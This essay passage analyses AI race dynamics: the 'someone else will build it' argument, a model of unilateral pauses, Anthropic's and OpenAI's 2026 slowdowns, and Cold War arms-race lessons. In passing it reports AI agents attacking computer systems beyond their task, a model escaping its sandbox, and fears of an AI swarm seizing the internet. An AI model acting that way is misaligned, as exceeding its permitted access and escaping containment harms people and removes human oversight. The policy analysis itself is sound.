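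Forecasts of Chinese AI progress have a poor record. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites evidence that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI, but DeepSeek's R1 surprised many who had underestimated China's progress.

The balance could shift if Chinese leaders themselves came to believe in a decisive advantage. Triolo thought in 2025 that officials in Beijing knew of the idea but had probably not thought it through. The clearest sign of change since then is a November 2026 article, discussed by jacquesthibs, in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals contrary to human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication. Some Chinese readers take "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser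 "intelligence burst", and others may see the article as the journal's own opinion. The article did not call for slowing down, but it focused on the danger of superintelligence, whereas American officials have more often talked about what they could gain from it.

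## Why AI developers say they cannot slow down alone

The heads of American AI companies have warned for years, as *Qiushi* did in November, that advanced AI could be catastrophic. They have gone on building it, usually on the ground that someone else would if they stopped. Philosophers call this the replaceability argument. Spelled out, it runs:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI at about the same time whether or not this company takes part.
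2. The developers who would take this company's place are less careful than it is.
3. If the company stops, the danger therefore arrives about as soon, and in worse hands.
4. So the company should keep building.

The argument's first premise is that if one company stops, somebody else will build the technology about as soon, but people often defend a weaker claim in its place. Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, observes a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that if a technology can be invented, somebody will invent it sooner or later (Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*). That may well be right, but "sooner or later" could mean thirty years, and a company that could put off a catastrophe for that long would have an excellent reason to stop.

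### What one company's pause is worth

Suppose four companies are working towards a dangerous level of AI. Company A is 12 months away from it, B is 14, C is 16 and D is 18. If A gets there first, the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent. The other three are less careful, so if one of them is first, the chance is 25 per cent. Each month of delay to the whole field gives safety researchers time to remove one percentage point of risk, whoever is first. Each company either pauses for a year or carries on at its present speed.

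| Who pauses for a year | Delay to the field | Who gets there first | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | A | 20% |
| B, C or D alone | None | A | 20% |
| A alone | 2 months | B | 23% |
| A and B | 4 months | C | 21% |
| A, B and C | 6 months | D | 19% |
| All four | 12 months | A | 8% |

A's managers can defend carrying on, because a pause by A alone raises the risk by three points. The managers of B, C and D can defend it more easily still, since none of these companies could delay the field by even a day by pausing alone. Each company can truthfully say that pausing alone would not help, yet the four together could cut the risk from 20 per cent to 8. The first premise is therefore true of each company as long as the others carry on, but not of the four acting together.

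The effect of A pausing alone depends on how long the pause delays everyone else. Let d be that delay in months, b the risk removed by each month of delay, and g the extra risk from having a less careful company in the lead. Pausing alone makes the world safer if bd is greater than g, which in this example requires a delay of more than five months. A's pause delays the others by only two months, the gap between A and B.

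That calculation assumes that B would keep up its speed without A to follow. B might slow down, because it would have less to copy or steal. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, expect an American slowdown to slow China for the same reason. If A's pause cut the other companies' speed by a third, B would need 21 months instead of 14. The pause would then delay the field by nine months and reduce the risk to 16 per cent, and A should pause even if nobody joined it. But A's engineers and customers might move to B. If B then needed only 13 months, the pause would delay the field by only one month and the risk would be 24 per cent.

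The second premise can also mislead the companies as a group. All four can believe they are the most careful, but at most one is right, and the others are continuing because of a mistaken belief.

### Forecast, selection and excuse

People who call advanced AI inevitable may be making a forecast, a claim about how competition works, or an excuse for what they are doing.

Calling AGI inevitable can be a forecast that it will arrive soon, given what companies and governments are likely to do. Such a forecast can be well supported, but much of what it predicts is the conduct of a few companies. When one of them cites the forecast as its reason to continue, it is partly citing a prediction of its own conduct. Unlike Merton's comet, which returns whatever astronomers expect, AGI will arrive only if somebody trains it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) calls humanity's passage to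 powerful AI "inevitable" and rejects the belief that doom is inevitable as "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". The belief that the technology is inevitable could be self-fulfilling in the same way.

The claim about competition is harder to answer because it does not depend on what anyone believes. The best version is in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) by Allan Dafoe, who co-ran the 2018 survey experiment on the arms race. Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own course and shapes society more than society shapes it. Scholars mostly use the term to dismiss a theory, but Dafoe defended a form of determinism that he called military-economic adaptationism, in which economic and military competition keep societies on a narrow range of paths. In his account, a society that refuses a powerful technology falls behind those that adopt it, until it adopts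 the technology too or loses its influence.

Suppose ten firms start at the same size. One adopts a new technology and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other nine refuse on principle and grow by 2 per cent. After 30 years the adopter produces more than the other nine combined, so most of the industry's output comes from the new technology even though none of the managers has changed their mind.

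If AI development works like this, questioning the race assumption achieves little, because a government or company that does so and slows down loses influence. But this kind of selection takes time, 30 years in the example. Dafoe thought that determinism and its critics could both be right at different scales, and that the deterministic pattern is clearest at large ones. A pattern that holds over centuries doesn't determine whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2048, or how many tests it has to pass first, and a company or legislature might hope to change both.

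Rules also affect which firms grow. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, holds that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others. If careless companies had to pay for the harm they caused, competition would favour careful ones. Without regulation, competition offers no protection against a mistake that is fatal the first time. Firms that adopt a bad technology normally shrink and others learn from them, but if an AI escaped everyone's control, no competitor would be left to learn from the mistake and take over.

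When "someone else will" is used as an excuse, it doesn't remove the blame, just as a burglar is no less guilty because other burglars rob houses on the same street. But a developer can also say it sincerely. As with opponents of American AI rules, the test is whether the developer would welcome a rule that bound everyone.

### The race in the companies' own words

OpenAI grew out of the replaceability argument. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman stated the argument's first premise outright and hinted at the second. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

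Three years later, OpenAI offered a partial remedy in its charter. It said it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions, and it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. Keeping the promise would leave one fewer competitor, but OpenAI would first have to recognise a rival as careful enough to deserve the help, which the second premise makes unlikely.

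Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, gives a more hopeful reason for taking part. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the founders thought a careful company could make AI safer than it would otherwise be. It would publish its safety methods, advocate for rules and attract good staff, and competitors would have to match it. Amodei calls this competition over safety instead of speed a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and finds that those companies then take more interest in those practices.

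Amodei concedes that the approach works best for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". This matters for the first premise, because if Anthropic's presence speeds up the field, the field would be slower without it. Anthropic can still argue that its safety work outweighs the acceleration, but that argument depends on the size of the two effects, and Anthropic can no longer say that AI would arrive just as soon without it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges the bargain a poor one because Anthropic draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be safe, and its best practices still fall far short of what superintelligence would require.

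Successive versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, have given this argument more weight. The first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. A version from October 2024 allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer had reached a dangerous level without comparable ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. The third version, published in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause alone and separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. One reason it gives is that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

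Whether the case in which A pauses alone describes Anthropic depends on how far behind the next company is and how much that company relies on Anthropic's work. A company that has promised to stop at a certain point gives its competitors some reason to think restraint is possible. Once it says that it will stop only if they do, they have to stop first or find a way for all of them to stop together.

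### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. The attack became known as the Hugging Face incident, after the model-sharing platform that the agents hacked. Amodei thought that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar motives might be able to take over the internet.

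His plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside inspectors get nearly the same access as employees and check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic adopted this step by itself.
- **Democratic coordination.** AI companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

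Anthropic would take only the first step alone. That step does not directly slow anything down, but it would let others see whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down.

The essay limits how far democracies can slow. Amodei argues, in a passage that Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, examines, that they can give up only as much time as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Beyond that point China would pull ahead, run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and be able to dominate democracies militarily even if it avoided them. (Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend.)

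Amodei thinks that an extra year or two spent on alignment would greatly reduce the danger. If China's best models are about six months behind, as most observers think, America could slow down by about six months without losing its lead, which is at most half of that time. The rest would have to come from an agreement with China, which Amodei wants to pursue through diplomacy, or from a longer lead, which he wants to pursue through export controls.

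Bauschard agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks the danger of a Chinese lead has been asserted more than shown. He asks which abilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how a better model would become military power without the necessary factories, energy and minerals. Like Katzke and Futerman, he warns that an overwhelming American lead might provoke Beijing into acting before it was too late. Another difficulty is that Amodei expects Chinese projects to run risks that American companies are preventing, although an American company's loss of control prompted his essay. He acknowledges that similar but milder incidents had happened at Anthropic.

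### When the rivals agreed

According to Martin, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with Amodei within 24 hours. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had already signed an open letter that summer asking the American government to support an international effort to pace AI research. Altman said that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that he accepted that a shift towards safety would have drawbacks but thought it worthwhile. He also said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's public share offering.

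The companies that say nobody else would slow down have all now said that they want to slow down too. This is at least evidence against the belief that their competitors would refuse every limit. Martin thinks they are nonetheless stuck in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. His description fits a stag hunt just as well, since a company that wants only assurance would slow down once it received it.

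Competition law is one obstacle to providing that assurance. Rivals that agree to limit what they produce may be breaking it, and Constantin reports that Amodei wanted an exemption from the American rules. These rules exist for good reason. Critics quoted in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) warn that a slowdown could strengthen the leading laboratories just as others were trying to catch up. Karpf similarly complains that Amodei was asking to slow a race his own company was winning.

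### What Anthropic delayed in November

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining its next frontier model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and is meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to safety projects. It will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to make later models more capable.

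When Anthropic delayed training new models, it kept selling its existing ones and continued its smaller-scale research, which can make up some of the lost time, as the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 explains in *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026). The same article reports that the evaluation group METR found Anthropic's rate of progress had nearly doubled in a year, mostly because the company was using AI in its own work. A pause that allows this work to continue leaves in place much of what makes progress fast.

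The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model to estimate that the delay would set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or one day for every two to three weeks of postponed pretraining (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The group expects waiting periods to achieve more, provided that companies keep to them while AI takes over AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence, so the two sets of figures are not independent.

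| Waiting period | AI research fully automated | AI able to do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days, Anthropic's experiment | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days, Amodei's proposed law | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later (for 60 days) |

The effects are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Even the longer wait falls well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

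The two rows also roughly show what Anthropic will do alone and what it wants to do only with others. It is willing to wait two weeks by itself, and wants a law to make everyone wait two or three months. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this indefensible. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. That argument holds only if pausing does delay the catastrophe, and a pause that put a more reckless company in front could bring it closer.

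Amodei's sincerity in wanting a law is open to dispute. His November essay proposes letting the government block the training of a dangerous model, the kind of rule a company trapped in a race ought to want. But 爱范儿 relays a complaint from Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI that Anthropic has sometimes lobbied for the opposite. A draft bill the company promoted would have narrowed the government's power to intervene in AI development and restricted the states.

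The rivals' response was weak. On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI did not announce a matching delay, and neither did any other leading developer in the following five days. That is too short to conclude much, especially since a competitor might slow down without announcing it.

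OpenAI had already paused on its own. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that the company had suspended frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, dates a similar OpenAI delay to September, so the company may have paused twice, or the two accounts may differ about one pause. Either way, OpenAI, a leading developer, slowed down without assurance that its competitors would, and later said that this had hurt it competitively. Anthropic's delay came two or three months later, and Amodei presented it as a higher standard of safety, not as a response to OpenAI.

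These episodes count against the unqualified claim that a developer cannot slow down alone, since two have done so and are still among the leaders. Shares in Anthropic, the second to do so, rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited in Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, although AI shares had fallen after the calls for restraint in September. But a delay worth two or three days is too small to show what would happen if a company gave up a whole year.

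### Does a pause hand over the lead?

The argument over longer pauses intensified that autumn, when the blogger Scott Alexander attacked a position he called "stop unilaterally, raise awareness" (SURA). Its supporters want worried companies to stop now and worried employees to resign. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander restates that his first choice is a pause that everyone agrees to, including governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. If both fail, he wants the careful companies to get as far ahead as they can and then use their lead to work on safety, releasing their AI just before less careful companies catch up.

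Decker (2026) gives the economic reason in *Three Points About AI Safety*. Safety is expensive, so a company can afford it only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, those behind would catch up, and everyone would take more risks. An AI company sponsors Decker's posts, though he says his views are independent. His reasoning is correct in the four-company example, where A's one-year pause raises the risk.

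The careful companies may not have a lead to use for safety work. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month by the time it matters. A month of safety work might not justify years of helping to speed up the field.

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that every competitor can use the same plan. Each can tell itself that it is the good side and must get there first, so the considerate version of the plan leads to the same conduct as the openly nationalist one. Buterin thinks that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. A could still be right about its competitors, but when B, C and D reason as A does, they produce the race that A then cites as its reason to continue.

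A pause can be conditional, however. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thinks the practical differences between Alexander and his opponents are smaller than they look. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a leading company stop its frontier training, move its researchers to alignment and products, and resume if others do not follow. In the example, A could stop for a month. If nobody joined it, A would resume and reach dangerous AI after 13 months, still a month ahead of B, and the risk would be 19 per cent instead of 20. If all the others joined for a year, the risk would be 8 per cent. A leader risks little by pausing for less time than its lead, which is the limit Amodei already applies to countries.

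Irving admits that such a pause is hard to run. The company has to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals are really slowing down, and companies seldom act on ambiguous evidence. Anthropic has not tried such a pause. It will extend its delay if the security and alignment work is unfinished in January, but not in response to anything OpenAI or Google does.

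## What earlier weapons races show about mistaken beliefs

Governments in the twentieth century repeatedly had to judge their rivals' weapons programs from ambiguous evidence, much as an AI company would have to judge its competitors if it paused on condition that they did too. Many of the governments' files are now open, so historians can compare what leaders believed about a rival's weapons with what the rival was building. American leaders twice feared losing a race in which they were far ahead, and once trusted a rival that was cheating. In the 1980s, a Soviet leader pulled out of part of a race that both sides had thought they could not leave.

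### The fear of a German atomic bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists, stayed in Germany when the war began. Scientists who had fled Hitler had good reason to fear that he would get an atomic bomb first. In 1942 the United States set up the Manhattan Project to build one. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013), a history of American atomic intelligence, describes a general belief that the German project was well ahead.

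Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, argue that Germany never started an atomic bomb programme, rather than starting one that failed. German wartime nuclear research cost an estimated 10 million marks, or about $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate, while the Manhattan Project cost $2 billion. In the spring of 1940, two refugees in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, worked out in a few days how a bomb could function. No physicist in Germany did the same, so officials there never had a proper basis for deciding whether to build one. Popp and colleagues think a uranium bomb was beyond Germany's means, but that a few plutonium bombs might just have been ready in 1944 if an all-out effort had begun by mid-1940.

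Mark Walker, the leading historian of the subject, disagrees with Popp and colleagues about the scientists. He accepts that the Nazi state never made the necessary industrial effort, but thinks the scientists worked as hard as they could with what they had. Popp and colleagues reply that German journals printed some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by people a bomb project would have needed. Neither side thinks Germany came close to a bomb.

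The Allies could read those journals too. Peierls went through them for the British and found no sign of a crash programme. According to the Federation of American Scientists (1994), British atomic scientists knew by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, but they made no great effort to alert the Americans, who did not accept what they were told. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory, warned that the apparent ignorance of a decisive point in a German paper might be feigned. His caution was reasonable, but it shows how hard such a fear is to disprove, since Germany could have published the same paper whether it was ignorant of the point or hiding what it knew.

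Better evidence came in November 1944, when an American intelligence mission called Alsos found German documents in Strasbourg. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes Goudsmit's later remark that this was eight months before the first American test.

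Much of the Manhattan Project was just starting up at that point. The first of its three large plutonium reactors had begun running in September, and the first plutonium from the reactors reached Los Alamos early in 1945. One of the main uranium plants did not begin processing until January. The Allies therefore learned that there was no German bomb before they had enough material for one of their own.

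They carried on partly because the project had become big. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak in mid-1944, and Popp and colleagues think its cost and momentum by then ruled out stopping. Its leaders also had other uses for the bomb. The war with Japan was not over, and some were already thinking about the Soviet Union. The physicist Joseph Rotblat remembers in *Rotblat Account* that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat wrote this down some forty years later and does not vouch for the exact words.

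Rotblat resigned and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. Few, if any, of his colleagues followed him, although many had joined because of Germany. When he asked why they stayed, most said they wanted to know whether the theory would work. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some agreed with him but feared for their careers. The historian Alex Wellerstein describes a gradual shift in the project's goal, from deterring Hitler to building a weapon for America to use first. Because the shift was gradual, there was no obvious point at which anyone had to decide whether to continue without the original reason.

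The belief about Germany was false, and it did not become self-fulfilling. German intelligence apparently had no idea how large the American effort was, so Germany did not respond to it. The Soviet Union did respond, with the help of spies, and tested its own bomb in 1949. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* argues that the Soviets could not have built their bomb so quickly without American secrets to steal. It also accepts that the American scientists were right to press for the project, given what they knew in 1942.

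American intelligence had estimated that 1953 was the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb. Houghton attributes the mistake to poor intelligence collection and to forecasts based mainly on American and German experience, a form of mirror-imaging. The United States thus overestimated Germany and then underestimated the Soviet Union, and discounting all alarming reports would have made the second error worse.

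### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Six weeks later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December, American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet missile programme had extremely high priority and might be a crash effort. By 1959 the US defense secretary was telling senators that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as America.

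In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of essays and declassified papers published by the CIA, Bird and Bird reproduce a table comparing the agencies' late 1959 estimates with the number of launchers the Soviets turned out to have.

| Date | Actual Soviet launchers | Air Force estimate | Agreed estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
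| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

Even the lowest figure for mid-1961 was 35 times too high. The United States had about 40 ICBMs at the time, according to the memoir of the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists quotes. That gave it a lead of about ten to one over the Soviet Union.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June accepted this as fact. But the first Soviet ICBM was so unwieldy that the Soviets deployed it at only one operational site while they developed better missiles.

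The interests of the American military services also affected the estimates. The Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat, produced the highest figures. In 1960 it expected about 200 Soviet missiles by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy expected about 50. But 50 was still more than twelve times the actual number, so self-interest cannot explain the whole error. Robert McNamara, who became defense secretary in 1961, said in the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that the Air Force had misread the data without meaning to mislead anybody.

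Some evidence against the missile gap existed well before anyone could settle the question. An expert panel had expected 20 to 30 Soviet test flights between November 1958 and July 1959, but there had been only 15 by late August. Roland Inlow, who led a group of CIA missile analysts, used information from American contractors to estimate that a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen anything on that scale. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the Soviet test range.

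The Air Force answered that American spy planes had not photographed large parts of the country. This was true, but it meant that finding empty sites could not prove the Air Force wrong until someone had searched nearly the whole country.

The first fully successful American reconnaissance satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 earlier spy-plane flights combined. Over the next year, suspected missile sites turned out to be something else or had barely been started. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported in the spring of 1961 that Khrushchev was bluffing. In September the intelligence agencies drastically cut their estimate of the number of Soviet missiles.

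The American build-up continued. McNamara's *Mutual Deterrence* speech (1967) lists 1,000 Minuteman ICBM launchers, 656 missile launchers on submarines and about 600 long-range bombers. American intelligence had not forecast a Soviet force of that size for some years. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963) found no sign that the Soviets were trying to match American numbers, though it did not expect them to accept inferiority. A later estimate, also published by the State Department, put the Soviet ICBM force at 250 to 350 launchers by mid-1965.

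McNamara defended the size of the American arsenal by saying that security depended on planning for the worst plausible case. By his own figures, 400 warheads would have killed a third of the Soviet population and destroyed half of Soviet industry, and the American forces on alert alone carried more than 2,200. He also conceded that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans.

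In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their ICBM launchers at the numbers they had built or begun, about 1,600 for the Soviet Union and 1,054 for the United States. The Soviet lead that Americans had feared in 1957 had become real, more than a decade late. This is the closest of the four cases to a self-fulfilling belief, but the American build-up was only one cause. Khrushchev's retreat in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gave Soviet leaders another reason to want parity, and they had been working on better missiles since the 1950s. They would probably have built a large force anyway, and the American build-up more likely affected its size and timing.

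### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 the United States announced that it was ending its offensive biological weapons programme, and it destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. Britain, which had already given up such weapons, proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, and in April 1972 the three countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention.

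Only a few months earlier, the Soviet leadership had approved a huge expansion of its own programme. Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), a summary of the history he wrote with Raymond Zilinskas, reports that some 40 to 50 facilities took part, many of them nominally civilian. Several plants could start making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls it by far the largest and most sophisticated programme of its kind.

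An anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979 made Western governments suspicious. They learned much more in October 1989, when the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain. By then the Soviets had been breaking the treaty for more than 14 years.

The United States may have given the Soviet Union a false belief to act on. From 1965, the FBI and the US Army passed Soviet intelligence misleading information about American chemical and biological weapons. After the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, they continued, using a double agent to tell the Soviets that America still had a secret offensive programme. White House and CIA officials found out in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year, about six months before the Soviet Union expanded its own programme.

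Leitenberg calls the operation incomprehensibly foolish but thinks that it did not influence the Soviet decision. The Central Committee papers that researchers obtained in 2006 never mention it, but this is weak evidence because they date from 1986 onwards and may not record the reasons for a decision made in 1971. His interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists are stronger evidence, as is the failure of Soviet intelligence to find any site where a secret American programme could have been operating. The Soviet Union had started its programme in 1928, when no other country had one, so it had never needed an American threat to justify it.

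The Soviets therefore did not match American restraint, but the United States seems to have lost little by it. Soviet delivery systems could not reach any American state except Alaska, and America had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it was better off holding back regardless of what the Soviets did. Its European allies faced more of the risk because they were within range. The example is a poor guide to a technology in which coming second might be fatal, as some American officials believe of AGI.

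The treaty also made cheating easy. The British draft had included on-site inspections and a ban on research, and the American and Soviet negotiators took out both.

Exposure did not end the programme either. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials raised it up to 15 times with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and his foreign minister. Gorbachev knew about the programme but denied that it existed. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that it existed and promised to abolish it, but he left the officials who ran it in their posts. Three Russian military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

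### Gorbachev and the treaty of 1987

These denials are a problem for anyone who credits Gorbachev's ideas with ending the Cold War. When he took office in March 1985, both sides were still adding nuclear missiles in Europe. The KGB had been watching since 1981 for signs of an American surprise attack that nobody in Washington was planning. Many American officials thought the Soviets would never accept inspections or give up more weapons than the United States did.

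Gorbachev and his advisers came to think that Soviet security depended partly on how safe the other side felt, because a frightened opponent would go on arming. They proposed limiting Soviet weapons to a "reasonable sufficiency". In effect, they accepted the theory of the security dilemma and tried to act on it.

Their new doctrine led to steps that other countries could observe. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and did not resume them for a year and a half, although the United States kept testing. In February 1987 he dropped his demand that any deal on intermediate-range missiles also limit the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned missile defence system. That December he and Reagan signed a treaty to abolish all their countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had eliminated 1,846 missiles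 and the United States 846, and each side's inspectors had checked the other's work.

American beliefs changed more slowly. Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983. When reporters in Moscow reminded him of this in May 1988, he said he had been talking about another era.

Scholars disagree about what changed Soviet policy. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2001), attribute the change mainly to economic decline. Soviet growth had been slowing for years, the armed forces took a much larger share of output than in the United States, and the country's isolation from Western companies made it harder to keep up technologically. They argue that these pressures were also pushing conservative officials towards retrenchment, and that the new ideas were largely a response to the same pressures.

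Robert English, in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* (2002), replied that decline did not dictate the response, and that a different leader could have tightened discipline at home and continued the confrontation more cheaply. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) traces particular decisions, including the halt to testing and the restrained response to SDI, to Soviet scientists who had worked for years with Western colleagues.

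Economic decline explains well why Soviet leaders wanted to spend less. It explains the 1987 treaty less well, because the Soviets had already paid for the missiles and saved little by destroying them. A government concerned only with its budget could have kept them and stopped building new ones, and would have had no financial reason to destroy more than twice as many as the Americans did. Decline was also visible by the late 1970s, yet the leaders of the time kept deploying new missiles and sent an army into Afghanistan. Gorbachev's ideas therefore seem to have affected what the Soviet Union gave up and when, though he might never have had the chance to try them if the economy had been healthy.

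The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a leader's change of mind may have little effect on some weapons programmes. Leitenberg writes that military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev, who was also losing control of the country in the months when the West was pressing him. Gorbachev's ideas had most effect on missiles that foreign inspectors could count, and much less on laboratories that no foreigner had seen.

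The treaty outlasted the Soviet Union, but the United States left it in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. China, which was never a party, had meanwhile built many missiles of the kind the treaty covered.

### What correcting a belief did and did not change

| Case | What leaders believed | What was true | When the error came out | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Germany was ahead | Germany had no bomb programme | Partly by 1943, firmly in November 1944 | The project continued, with Japan and the Soviet Union as new reasons |
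| Missile gap | The Soviets would soon have hundreds of ICBMs | They had four in mid-1961 | By September 1961 | America built 1,000 Minuteman launchers and the Soviets later overtook it in ICBMs |
| Biological weapons | The Soviets would keep the 1972 treaty | They were expanding their programme | October 1989 | The Soviets denied it, and the programme outlived the Soviet Union |
| Missiles in Europe | The Soviets feared a surprise attack, and Americans doubted that Moscow would accept deep cuts | No attack was planned, and Gorbachev accepted them | Gradually, from 1985 to 1988 | Both sides destroyed a whole class of missiles |

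The critics of the AI race are right that a false belief can start or speed up a weapons programme. Fear of a German bomb led the Allies to start the Manhattan Project, and belief in a missile gap led the Americans to build missiles faster. Both cases also suggest that correcting the belief may come too late to stop the programme. The Allies corrected their belief about Germany about two years after setting up the Manhattan Project, and the Americans took four years to correct theirs about the missile gap. By then, each programme had a workforce and a budget, and officials had found further reasons for it. If the American government stopped believing that China was racing to build AGI, it would likewise still have the data centres and defence contracts that the belief had helped to justify.

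Delay is only part of the explanation, because the Cold War missile race was already decades old when Gorbachev changed course. Unlike the Manhattan Project's scientists, he had authority over the weapons. He was also willing to act before the Americans did, and they could check what he had done.

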